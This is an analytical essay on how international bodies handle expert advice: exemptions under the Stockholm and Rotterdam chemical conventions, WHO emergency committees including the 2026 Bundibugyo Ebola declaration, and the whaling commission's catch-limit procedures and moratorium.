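Peter Dawson of New Zealand, who chaired the committee, told members that a scientific body needed a scientific basis for any exemption. He pointed to papers that China had submitted as an example of the information required. The Kenyan member asked how countries without China's research capacity could be expected to produce similar papers. Dawson said one option was to recommend a ban with unspecified exemptions, which would have left the details to the conference.

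In the end the committee recommended exemptions for seven uses:

- three groups of rice pests
- scale insects on citrus
- grubs on peanuts
- beetles on sugarcane
- locusts
- ticks on cattle
- borers and termites in the foundations of buildings

Several of these match requests made early in the review by China (rice, citrus and peanuts), India (locusts) and Kenya (cattle). The member from Cameroon wanted an exemption for weevils on cotton, and the member from Sierra Leone wanted one for maize, but a working group had concluded that affordable alternatives were available for both crops. The Sierra Leonean member was still waiting for more details requested from the ministry at home. So the list probably reflected which governments had submitted their evidence on time, as well as where farmers had no good alternative.

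Both members warned that the matter would come up again at the conference. The committee added a note that some countries might need more time to phase out certain uses. The member from Cameroon answered that the reasons given for the accepted exemptions would apply just as well to other crops.

In Geneva in the spring of 2025, the parties first established that nobody wanted a general exemption for agriculture, but many then asked for exemptions for particular crops and pests. PAN International (2025), a network of groups that campaign against hazardous pesticides, counted 22 exempted uses in the final decision. It named Uruguay, which wanted to control maize pests, and Costa Rica, which grows pineapples, among the countries that had asked for more exemptions. The decision also exempts the control of leaf-cutting ants on farms.

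Critics see this as a way to bypass scientific review. The committee had spent a year on alternatives and had considered at least some of these uses, but PAN International said the conference accepted new requests "without any evaluation". When the committee discussed the outcome on 29 September 2025, IPEN's representative argued that governments had added many exemptions "just in case". A South African observer said the conference appeared to have undone the committee's work, and wanted countries to show that they had assessed several alternatives before receiving an exemption.

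Defenders of the exemptions cite food security and conditions that the committee missed. An alternative that works on a large, well-equipped farm may be too expensive for a smallholder or untested on the local pest. The member from Cameroon welcomed the conference's flexibility and complained that the committee had passed over some requests despite the evidence for them. Dawson took a middle position, saying that parties were entitled to ask for more exemptions but the committee had had little time to review all the uses.

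The defenders' good explanation for why some requests came late doesn't show that farmers needed all the extra exemptions. The conference was in a poor position to find out, because its negotiators had several other chemicals to deal with and were bargaining as well as assessing evidence.

Rich governments did the same thing, so lack of research capacity can't be the whole explanation either. At the same conference, the parties added a long list of exemptions for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, including one, which may last until 2041, for coatings on ammunition. In the closing session, the EU urged parties to stop adding exemptions this way, but an observer recalled that the EU had itself asked for defence exemptions for the paraffins. The parties also reopened the committee's definition of which paraffins the ban covered. That discussion ran into the second week, when many of the delegations'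 chemical experts had already gone home.

The Finnish member of the committee gave a more mundane explanation in the same September discussion, saying that several governments had looked into their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee had finished its work, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not provided information. If that is right, earlier national surveys would prevent many of the late requests. The parties also asked the committee to prepare a report on the paraffin exemptions in time for their 2031 conference.

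Late requests for exemptions are much less of a problem when nobody needs the chemical. The parties listed PFHxS, a fluorinated chemical, in 2022 and methoxychlor in 2023, both without exemptions. The committee's advice on exemptions matters most for chemicals in wide use, and in 2025 governments departed furthest from it on those chemicals.

### UV-328 and a few grams per aircraft

Until 2025 the parties had added exemptions only while deciding on a listing. That year they reopened an existing listing to add exemptions.

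During the review of UV-328, the airline industry assured the committee that it was already moving to alternatives for the tapes and adhesives in aircraft. The parties listed the chemical in May 2023 without an exemption for those uses. It then turned out that nearly 4,000 aircraft on their way to buyers in more than 60 countries contained it. Each had 8 or 9 grams, or roughly 35 kilograms in total. A country that took delivery of these aircraft could have breached the treaty.

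Several parties dealt with this by opting out. But an opt-out covers the whole listing, so a party that opted out over a few grams per aircraft also escaped the ban on UV-328 in every other product. Ethiopia proposed a new exemption that would cover only the aircraft uses.

The amount of UV-328 hardly mattered, but the precedent worried the negotiators. If an industry could correct the record two years after a ban, companies would have less reason to give the committee accurate information from the start. The parties therefore accepted the exemption with conditions. It covers use but not production, and it expires by the end of 2030. Countries that rely on it must report every year, and the committee will assess those reports for the 2027 conference. A companion decision "strongly urges" parties not to add exemptions in this way again.

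That wording does not bind anyone, and another party could use the same procedure next time. The committee had no say in whether the exemption was justified. When the Kenyan member asked whether the committee would discuss the change, Dawson explained that the conference had given it no mandate to do so and had already amended the annex.

Still, refusing Ethiopia's request could have left more countries outside the listing. A limited exemption with annual reports is probably better than several more opt-outs, at least for a chemical present in such small amounts. It is more troubling that the committee's members rely on companies to tell them where a chemical is used, and here an industry association was wrong about its own products.

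### The same insecticide under the Rotterdam Convention

A few days after the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, the parties to the 1998 Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, failed to agree even to share information about it. When a chemical is listed in the Rotterdam Convention's Annex III, each importing country decides whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries must make sure their companies follow that decision. This procedure is called prior informed consent, and it doesn't ban the chemical.

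The Rotterdam Convention has its own expert body, the Chemical Review Committee. It reviews a chemical once countries in at least two regions have reported that they ban or severely restrict it. It can also consider pesticide formulations that have proved especially dangerous in use. If the reports meet the convention's criteria, the committee drafts a guidance document and recommends a listing. The two treaties share a secretariat and hold their conferences together, but they have different rules for acting on what the experts recommend:

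| | Stockholm Convention | Rotterdam Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What a listing requires | Eliminate or restrict the chemical, or reduce its release as a by-product | Respect the importing country's decision |
| How the expert committee decides | Consensus, or two-thirds as a last resort | Consensus, or two-thirds as a last resort |
| How the parties decide | Consensus, or three-fourths as a last resort | Consensus only |
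| Ways for a party to avoid a listing | Exemption, opt-out, or not opting in | None |
| Recommended chemicals listed in 2025 | Three out of three | Two out of ten |

The oldest dispute concerns chrysotile, or white asbestos, which first came up for listing in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022). The parties agreed that year that it met the criteria, but they have failed to list it since, and six of them objected in 2025. The parties also accepted that formulations of the weedkiller paraquat met the criteria, but have not listed them. Guatemala, Argentina, Paraguay, Ecuador, Guyana and Venezuela opposed listing them in 2025.

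In 2025, an objection from Russia left chlorpyrifos among the chemicals awaiting listing under the Rotterdam Convention. Many countries supported the listing, but Russia disputed that the criteria had been met. One objection was enough to block it, whereas the Stockholm Convention's rules would have let three-fourths of the parties outvote Russia. Mercury and methyl bromide also failed to be listed, partly because some governments thought the treaties already controlling them were sufficient. Some also worried that listing methyl bromide would disrupt the quarantine treatments that the Montreal Protocol allows.

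Governments fight harder over the Rotterdam Convention, which is about sharing information, than over the Stockholm Convention, which imposes bans, partly because a Rotterdam listing has effects outside the treaty. The SDG Knowledge Hub, a news service on sustainable development, points out that a listing can classify a pesticide as highly hazardous. The goal of a separate global framework is to end the use of such pesticides in agriculture by 2035. Argentina and others say that private certifiers treat a listing as a ban and shut their farmers out of markets. Observers at the conference were sceptical, because the main certifiers had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. Trade interests do seem to matter, though, since producer countries account for almost all the opposition to the eight chemicals that failed to be listed in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

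The voting rule is probably the most important difference between the treaties, but there are others. A government that objects to a Stockholm listing can ask for an exemption or opt out, so it has less need to block the listing for everyone else. Rotterdam listings take effect for all parties on the same date, and a government that objects can protect itself only with a veto. The Stockholm Convention also has a funding mechanism to help developing countries comply, which the Rotterdam Convention lacks.

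In 2023, after the parties had failed to list six of the seven chemicals under consideration, some governments tried to get around the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Prior informed consent would have applied to those chemicals among the countries that ratified the change, while the objectors could have stayed out. Amending the convention's text takes a three-fourths majority, so a few objectors could not block the proposal alone, but it fell just short of that majority when the parties voted.

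The parties tried again in 2025 with less ambitious ideas. Kazakhstan suggested dropping a chemical from the agenda after three conferences had failed to agree on listing it, which would have rewarded the countries blocking it. Kazakhstan later withdrew the proposal. Brazil blamed the committee for recommending chemicals on the basis of poor national regulations and wanted a permanent body to examine the treaty's effectiveness. Others replied that the committee was doing its job and that the problem arose at the conference. The parties settled on more training for committee members and more information gathering, neither of which would stop one government alone from blocking a listing.

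Opposition does sometimes fade. The two pesticides that got through in 2025, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, had been stuck for about ten years because countries that used them objected, but by 2025 no country still objected.

Meanwhile, the experts keep sending recommendations. In September 2025 they proposed listing methyl-parathion, another highly toxic pesticide, according to the BRS Conventions' *Protecting People and the Planet* (2025). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* shows eight more candidates on their agenda for September 2026, including endrin, an insecticide that the Stockholm Convention has banned from the start. The next conference, planned for Panama City in April 2027, will consider methyl-parathion along with the eight chemicals left over from 2025.

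## What power do WHO emergency committees have?

WHO's emergency committees only give advice. The Director-General alone can declare an international health emergency, and governments have no vote. But the committees have had more influence than their advisory role suggests. For 17 years no Director-General declared an emergency without convening a committee first, and some declarations came weeks or months late because a committee had advised against them. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, has departed from the usual practice twice. He declared an emergency over mpox in July 2022 although most of the committee opposed it, and one over Ebola in May 2026 before any committee had met.

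### How the Director-General picks a committee

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General keeps a roster of experts. Each party can have one person put on it, and the Director-General appoints the rest. When an outbreak looks serious, the Director-General picks a separate committee for it from the roster and WHO's other expert panels, considering the expertise needed and geographical balance. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The COVID-19 committee had 15 members, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), an account by one of them.

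A committee can meet online and at short notice. The first one met by teleconference on 25 April 2009 to discuss a new strain of influenza, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. (Its members' links to drug companies later caused a dispute.)

The Director-General can ask a committee whether an event is an emergency, whether an existing emergency is over, and what temporary recommendations WHO should make to governments. The Director-General sets the agenda and can give the members draft recommendations. The affected country may present its views but can't delay the meeting to do so. Afterwards the committee writes a short report, and WHO must send the committee's views and a list of its members to all parties.

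The Regulations have no rule for how a divided emergency committee should reach a view. They do have one for WHO's review committees, which are separate expert groups whose work includes advising on amendments to the Regulations. Review committees decide by majority, and members who disagree can attach a written dissent.

### The legal test, and why one official applies it

The full name for an emergency of this kind is a "public health emergency of international concern", or PHEIC. The definition, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), has three parts:

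- The event is extraordinary.
- It poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
- It may require a coordinated international response.

The second and third parts concern a risk and a possible need, so the disease doesn't have to have crossed a border yet.

Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider information from the affected country, a questionnaire annexed to the Regulations, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. The article doesn't give the committee's advice any special weight.

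The Director-General must first consult the affected country. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee only what to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee gives its view on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The affected country can argue against a declaration but can't veto it.

One reason for giving the power to one official is speed, since a vote of nearly 200 governments could take months. Another is that governments have a stake in the decision, because an affected country can lose trade and tourists as soon as WHO raises the alarm. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, China was slow to report its cases, and WHO issued travel warnings without clear legal authority. Governments rewrote the Regulations two years later and created the present power. The legal scholar David Fidler,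 quoted in Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, called it "radical". Governments probably accepted it because a declaration has few binding consequences.

### What a declaration changes

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". The Director-General might advise an affected country to screen departing travellers, or advise other countries to keep their borders open. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they are not supposed to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO has not kept strictly to that limit. It declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations in late 2025.

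The recommendations have some indirect legal effect. A country that goes beyond them by turning away travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons and scientific evidence. It must report the measure within 48 hours, unless a recommendation covers it, and review it within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't force it to.

A declaration also lets WHO share outbreak information that the affected government gave it in confidence. Since September 2025, a declaration has required WHO to work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and medicines during the emergency. Parties must help on request, "subject to applicable law and available resources", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

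In practice, a declaration mostly brings attention and money, and does much less to restrain other governments. States have not complied with WHO's recommendations in past emergencies, as Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) points out. In October 2014, for example, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the West African countries worst hit by Ebola, although WHO had advised against travel bans.

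### Four slow declarations and a fast one

| Event | Committee's advice | Declaration | Cases known by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Yes, unanimously (August 2014) | 8 August 2014 | About 1,700 |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | No (October 2018, April and June 2019), then yes (July 2019) | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 |
| COVID-19 | Divided (22–23 January 2020), then yes, almost unanimously (30 January) | 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 |
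| Mpox | No, reportedly by 11 to 3 (June 2022), then by 9 to 6 (July 2022) | 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | Yes, two days after the declaration (May 2026) | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed, about 250 suspected |

The committee wasn't responsible for the delay in 2014, because it can't meet until the Director-General convenes it. WHO reported the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March, but Director-General Margaret Chan didn't convene a committee until August. At its first meeting, the committee agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an international emergency. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO documents from June 2014 in which officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, hurt their mining industries and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca.

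*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, an article on the lessons of that epidemic, also blamed the criteria, arguing that WHO gave too much weight to the current number of cases and too little to whether a country needed outside help. On that view, an outbreak in a country with very few doctors could qualify while it was still small.

In 2018 and 2019, the committee delayed an emergency declaration over an Ebola outbreak in a conflict zone in eastern DRC, advising against it three times in nine months. By the third meeting, on 14 June 2019, the virus had reached Uganda. The committee accepted that the event was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but it advised against a declaration because it judged that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that a declaration offered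 little to gain and potentially a lot to lose. The committee changed its advice a month later, after a case in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda.

The COVID-19 committee was divided almost evenly on 22 January 2020, according to its chair, Didier Houssin. It met again the next day, and several members still thought it too early to declare an emergency, given its "restrictive and binary nature". WHO knew of fewer than 600 cases then, almost all in China. The committee asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). When it met a week later, the known cases had risen more than tenfold, and Tedros declared the emergency that day.

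That week's delay probably mattered less than what governments did afterwards. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also found that most countries did very little throughout February, after WHO had declared the emergency.

The disagreement over mpox was less about the facts. Members who opposed a declaration in July 2022 pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, who might face more stigma if WHO declared an emergency. The other members thought the outbreak met all three criteria. Tedros acknowledged that the committee had not reached a consensus, then sided with the minority and declared an emergency. WHO published both groups' arguments, so outsiders could see why the majority had opposed a declaration.

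### Did the committees weigh trade and politics?

Critics say that the committees, and sometimes WHO's own officials, considered factors outside the legal definition. Opinio Juris makes this charge about COVID-19, arguing that WHO failed to interpret and apply the rules its members had agreed. The June 2019 decision is probably better evidence for it. The committee had accepted that the first two criteria were met, and an international response was already under way in DRC, so it's hard to see how the third was not. It is reasonable to consider whether formal recommendations would help, but that is not part of the definition.

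Defenders can reply that the Regulations' stated purpose includes avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade", and that the Director-General must also assess the risk of interference with traffic. The visa bans of 2014 had shown that countries could overreact. A declaration that led neighbouring countries to close their borders could have kept health workers and supplies out of eastern DRC and made the outbreak worse.

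This reply works better for the recommendations than for the declaration. Under the Regulations, the Director-General should prefer measures that restrict trade and travel no more than necessary, so trade clearly belongs in the choice of measures. For the declaration itself, likely disruption to trade seems, under the Regulations, to be a reason to treat an event as an international concern, though the committees sometimes treated it as a reason to hold back. In the annexed questionnaire, which countries use to decide whether to notify WHO of an event, a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions counts towards notifying.

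Specialists in infectious disease can judge how a virus is likely to spread, but they have no particular skill in predicting which countries will close their borders. If someone has to predict that, the Director-General, who talks to governments every day, seems better placed to do it.

Two studies compared the committees' published statements with the criteria. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) covered 66 statements on nine events. It found that the committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and didn't explain which ones an event had met. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein) later examined 101 statements and found the same inconsistency, although the statements had become more detailed and better argued since COVID-19.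 It recommends a standard interpretation of the criteria.

Neither study can show that politics influenced the advice, because published statements don't record everything that members discussed. Both do show that readers of those statements often couldn't have ruled out political influence.

Some African health officials have stopped relying on WHO's alarm alone. *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes how the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, an agency of the African Union, set up its own system for declaring continental emergencies. It declared one over mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared its second mpox emergency. (WHO ended that one in September 2025.)

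### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of changes to the Regulations, and other governments soon added their own, bringing the total to more than 300. The World Health Assembly adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024.

The best-known change is a new, higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The event must already be an international emergency, a communicable disease must be the cause, and it must meet four more conditions:

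- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert, by the same procedure as any other emergency. Under the International Health Regulations alone, the higher level adds hardly any duties. For example, the new provisions on access to vaccines and medicines apply equally at both levels.

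The level that governments added at the top of the scale also doesn't solve the problem that the COVID-19 committee complained about in January 2020. Members who thought it too early for a full emergency had nothing milder to recommend. Governments considered an "early action alert" for events below the emergency threshold but rejected it, even though the delays had happened at that stage.

Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that doesn't reject them in time, much like changes to the Stockholm Convention's lists. WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024. Most had ten months to object, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them:

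- Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, apparently for political reasons, mostly to do with sovereignty
- Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines, which said they needed parliamentary approval first

The second group intends to withdraw its rejections once parliaments have agreed. Germany, for example, told WHO that it "greatly regrets" having to reject the changes because its legislation wasn't ready. These rejections happened partly because a 2022 amendment cut the time for objecting from 18 months to ten so that future changes would take effect sooner. Several parliaments couldn't work that fast, and their governments had to reject amendments they supported. A treaty on AI that relied on short opt-out periods could easily run into the same problem.

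If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, it won't be clear what that means for states that have rejected the new level. The consequences would be small under the Regulations but could be larger under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. That agreement has no alarm procedure of its own and relies on the Director-General's decisions under the Regulations. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would have to offer WHO rapid access to a share of their vaccines, medicines and tests, with a target of 20% of production. The Director-General's finding would then trigger obligations without another vote by governments, so governments and companies would have much more reason to dispute it.

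The agreement isn't in force yet. It can't open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Governments were still negotiating the annex in July 2026 (WHO, 2026), and WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG)* (2026) lists another round from 2 to 13 November.

### Ebola in 2026

The amended Regulations had their first big test in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, broke out in Ituri, a conflict-ridden province of DRC. The virus has no approved vaccine or treatment. On 15 and 16 May, Uganda reported two cases in its capital, Kampala, in travellers from DRC with no apparent link to each other. Tedros consulted both governments and declared an emergency on 17 May, before convening a committee. Three days later, he said he was the first Director-General to do so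 (WHO, 2026).

The text of the Regulations supports him fairly well. Both governments had been consulted under the paragraph that, where the affected countries agree, leaves only the recommendations to the committee. Another paragraph does list the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider", which seems to assume that the advice comes first. If either government had objected, Tedros would have had to go to the committee before deciding. (Some proposals for an international AI body would give its head similar powers to act first and consult later.)

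WHO's declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gave reasons for each of the three criteria. For instance, eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than had been detected. On why the event was not a pandemic emergency, the declaration said only that it did not meet the criteria. The committee met on 19 May and agreed on both points.

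Tedros still waited until after the meeting to issue formal recommendations. The declaration came with what WHO called "advice", and the temporary recommendations followed on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The two documents largely overlap, but the later one is worded more cautiously on borders. On 17 May WHO said that no country should close its borders and that such measures had "no basis in science", whereas on 22 May it said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry at that time. Waiting for the committee would have delayed the declaration by at least two days without changing the committee's advice on whether to make it.

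The epidemic kept growing despite the early alarm. By late August, when the committee's second report came out, Uganda had contained its outbreak and had found no new cases since 16 July, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records the committee's "grave concern" about the rapid growth in DRC. By 17 November, DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The committee met for a third time that day, and Tedros kept the emergency in force on its advice. A week later the count had passed 12,000, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

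WHO names rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response, and 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before the November meeting happened outside treatment centres. The temporary recommendations in May included a request for the two governments to negotiate safe corridors for health workers and patients, which neither the committee nor the Director-General could provide. A later declaration might still have led to an even larger epidemic.

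## Why did the whaling commission set its scientists' advice aside?

In the early 1960s, the International Whaling Commission let whalers take far more whales than its scientists advised. Since the 1990s it has gone against them in the opposite direction, allowing no commercial whaling even though they have a formula for catches they consider safe. The commission's politics reversed between those periods, but changing a limit still takes three-fourths of the votes. A minority could therefore keep quotas high in 1964 and could keep them at zero today.

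### The 1946 convention and its Scientific Committee

The whaling convention puts catch limits, seasons and protected species in a Schedule, which the commission can amend without ratification. Amendments "shall be based on scientific findings" and must take into consideration the interests of the whaling industry and of consumers of whale products (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). The convention doesn't specify whose findings count or what to do when scientists disagree.

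A government can avoid a limit in three ways. It can object within 90 days, which gives the others more time to object too, and the amendment then binds only those that haven't. It can issue its own permits to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". Or it can leave the convention at about six months' notice. Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, doubted that governments would have approved the convention without the right to object. (Ray Gambell was the commission's secretary at the time.)

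The commission set up its Scientific Committee in 1950. Governments appoint most of the members, and each can send as many scientists as it likes. Outside specialists can take part by invitation but have no vote. The heads of the national delegations elect the chair. According to Donovan and Hammond's *Scientific Committee Handbook*, which describes the rules as of about 2010, the committee does not vote on scientific questions. A government therefore can't pack the committee to win a vote on the science, but it can make sure that a member disputes a finding it dislikes.

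### Blue whale units

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the 20th century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Most of the early disputes were about the Antarctic, where governments set a single catch limit for all the large baleen whales, counted in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The limit for the 1946/47 season was 16,000 units, about two-thirds of the average catch before the war.

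Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* traces the unit to the 1930s, when whaling companies tried to prop up the price of oil by limiting production. The unit measured oil and did nothing to protect any one species. Whalers took blue whales for as long as they could find them, then fin whales, then sei whales. The blue whale catch fell from nearly 30,000 in a single season in the 1930s to about a hundred a year by the mid-1960s.

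The convention also barred the commission from dividing the limit among ships or companies, so every fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the season closed. The Netherlands and Norway left in 1959 when governments couldn't agree on national shares, and the commission set no Antarctic limit for the next two seasons. Both came back after the whaling countries met outside the commission and agreed on shares in 1962.

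The quota for fin whales was only slightly too high at first. The British fisheries scientist John Gulland thought it was perhaps 10% more than the stock could sustain. But the quota stayed the same as the stock shrank and could replace fewer whales each year, so the decline sped up. When scientists urged a cut, the whaling countries said there was too little evidence.

Around 1960 the commission appointed three outside experts in population dynamics, from the United States, New Zealand and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, to settle the matter. Gulland joined them later. Whalers had been catching about 25,000 fin whales a season, and the experts forecast a collapse. The next catch was 13,853, and Gulland reports in *The Plight of the Whales* that the forecast was within 150 of that figure.

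The advice did not persuade the governments whose votes were needed. At the commission's 1964 meeting in Sandefjord, Norway, hardly anyone disputed the findings, but Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union said their whaling industries were in too poor a state to bear a large cut in the catch. Every other member voted for one, but they fell short of the required three-fourths majority. Those members would not vote for a limit much above what the evidence supported, so the commission was deadlocked.

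In 1965 the scientists advised a limit of 2,500 units for the next season. The commission agreed on 4,500 and promised to go below the sustainable level within three years. According to an editorial note printed with Gulland's article, whalers killed some 20,000 sei whales in the 1964/65 season, about a third of the Antarctic stock. When the commission voted to protect blue whales throughout the Antarctic, all the countries with factory fleets there objected, which left one stretch of ocean open to their fleets.

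Protection for blue whales finally covered the whole Southern Hemisphere in 1967. The promised quota cuts took longer than planned, partly because the scientists learned more about how whales age and had to lower their estimates of how much hunting the stocks could sustain. Separate limits for each species replaced the blue whale unit in 1972, more than ten years after the commission brought in the outside experts.

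By 1964 better evidence had settled the facts, but the whaling countries still had fleets to pay for. Gulland pointed out that whales belonged to nobody until someone caught them, so no company gained by leaving them in the sea. By 1965 Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling, so fewer governments had anything to lose from later cuts, which probably made the scientists' advice easier to follow.

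### The New Management Procedure

In 1972 a UN conference on the environment called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The commission responded two years later with a formula, the New Management Procedure, which set a separate catch limit for each stock.

The formula depended on the idea of maximum sustainable yield. A whale population near its natural size hardly grows, and a very small one adds few whales because it has few mothers. The yearly surplus is largest somewhere in between, often assumed to be at about 60% of the original number, and in theory whalers can take that surplus indefinitely. For safety, the commission limited catches to 90% of that largest surplus. Once a stock was below the level that produces it, the limit dropped by 10% for every 1% the stock fell short.

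Take a stock that originally had 100,000 whales, with a best level of 60,000 and a maximum yield of 1,000 whales a year:

| Estimated number of whales | Class of stock | Yearly catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than 72,000 | Initial management stock | 900 |
| 60,000 to 72,000 | Sustained management stock | 900 |
| 57,000 | Sustained management stock | 450 |
| 54,000 or fewer | Protection stock (or on its borderline) | 0 |

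The Scientific Committee advised on how to classify each stock, and the commission then set the catch limit. In theory, this left governments much less to bargain over than the old system had.

A 10% drop in the estimate, from 60,000 whales to 54,000, cut the quota from 900 to zero, but surveys of whales are often off by much more than 10%. The formula also needed the stock's original size, which the scientists had to estimate from old catch records. If they decided that there had once been 112,000 whales instead of 100,000, the best level rose to 67,200. A stock of 60,000 was then more than 10% below that level, so it became a protection stock even though no whales had been lost.

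The formula was supposed to take the politics out of quotas, but it gave every delegation a reason to fight over the inputs. Gambell records that the scientists updated their estimates every year and the limits swung widely, especially for stocks near the best level. By the early 1980s the committee could hardly agree on any classification or catch limit, except for stocks so depleted that they clearly needed protection.

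### Did science support the moratorium?

In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero for all stocks from the 1985/86 season. This decision is known as the moratorium, though the Schedule doesn't use the word. The commission promised to keep the decision under review "based upon the best scientific advice", and to make a comprehensive assessment and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest.

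The vote was possible because the commission's membership had more than doubled since the mid-1970s, and most of the new members did no whaling. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru later withdrew its objection, and so did Japan, which risked losing fishing rights in American waters under a US law penalizing countries that undermined conservation agreements. Norway kept its objection and is still not bound.

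Whaling governments argued that the moratorium broke the convention's rule that amendments must rest on scientific findings. The Scientific Committee had not advised a halt for every stock, and some stocks were large. Antarctic minke whales, for example, numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Gambell agreed with the governments on the law, writing that the commission had acted "without regard to the requirement" for a scientific basis.

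Supporters answered that the scientists could no longer say what catch was safe. They argued that after a century in which whalers had depleted one species after another, those who wanted to hunt should have to show that it would do no harm. Gambell also names the committee's deadlock as an important factor in the decision.

A catch limit of zero everywhere was hard to defend as a finding about each stock, but it was reasonable as a temporary response to a formula that had broken down. The text of the decision presented it as temporary. The supporters' case weakened once the scientists had repaired the formula.

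### The Revised Management Procedure

The scientists started again by asking what a formula could do with the poor data they were likely to have. Working alone or in pairs, scientists wrote five competing procedures, and the committee tested them against one another on computers.

A test starts with an imaginary whale population whose true size the testers know. The procedure receives only simulated survey results, with random errors added, and uses them to set a catch limit. The computer removes that many whales, lets the rest breed and repeats the cycle for 100 years. *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* explains that the testers then score each procedure on competing aims: how well it conserves the stock, how much it lets people catch, and how steady the limits are. The committee also tested whether the procedures would fail when faced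 with biased surveys, false catch records and sudden die-offs.

In 1991 the committee recommended the procedure written by Justin Cooke, although a minority dissented. Its central part, the catch limit algorithm, needs only estimates of whale numbers from sighting surveys and the record of past catches. It fits a simple population model to these data to estimate how depleted the stock is and what share of it whalers could safely take each year.

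The version the scientists recommended set the limit at zero for any stock below half its original size. Above that, the limit rose in a straight line with the size of the stock, and for a stock that nobody had hunted it reached one and a half times the highest sustainable rate. If that rate was 2% a year, whalers could take 1.5% of a stock at three-quarters of its original size, or 150 whales out of 10,000. The new formula raised the limit more gradually than the old one, which had gone from zero to the full quota between 54% and 60% of the original size.

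The algorithm also allows for uncertainty. It calculates a range of possible limits, each with a probability, and uses the median. Limits then hold for several years, so that one odd survey doesn't disrupt them. If nobody surveys the stock for ten years, the limit starts to fall by a fifth of the recent average catch every year until it reaches zero or new data arrive. A whaling country would therefore have to pay for surveys to keep its quota, whereas under the old system it could profit from doubt about the numbers.

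The commission accepted the procedure as a basis for further work but made it stricter, raising the cut-off from 50% to 54% of the original size and setting a long-term target of 72%. In 1992 it also recognised that the old rules were deficient, but they stayed in the Schedule as the legal basis for classifying stocks, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998* (1998).

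### The chair's resignation

The committee had finished the procedure by the commission's May 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Its chair, Philip Hammond, said the committee backed it unanimously. The commission declined to adopt it. Hammond, a British specialist in whales and seals, resigned as chair but stayed on the committee.

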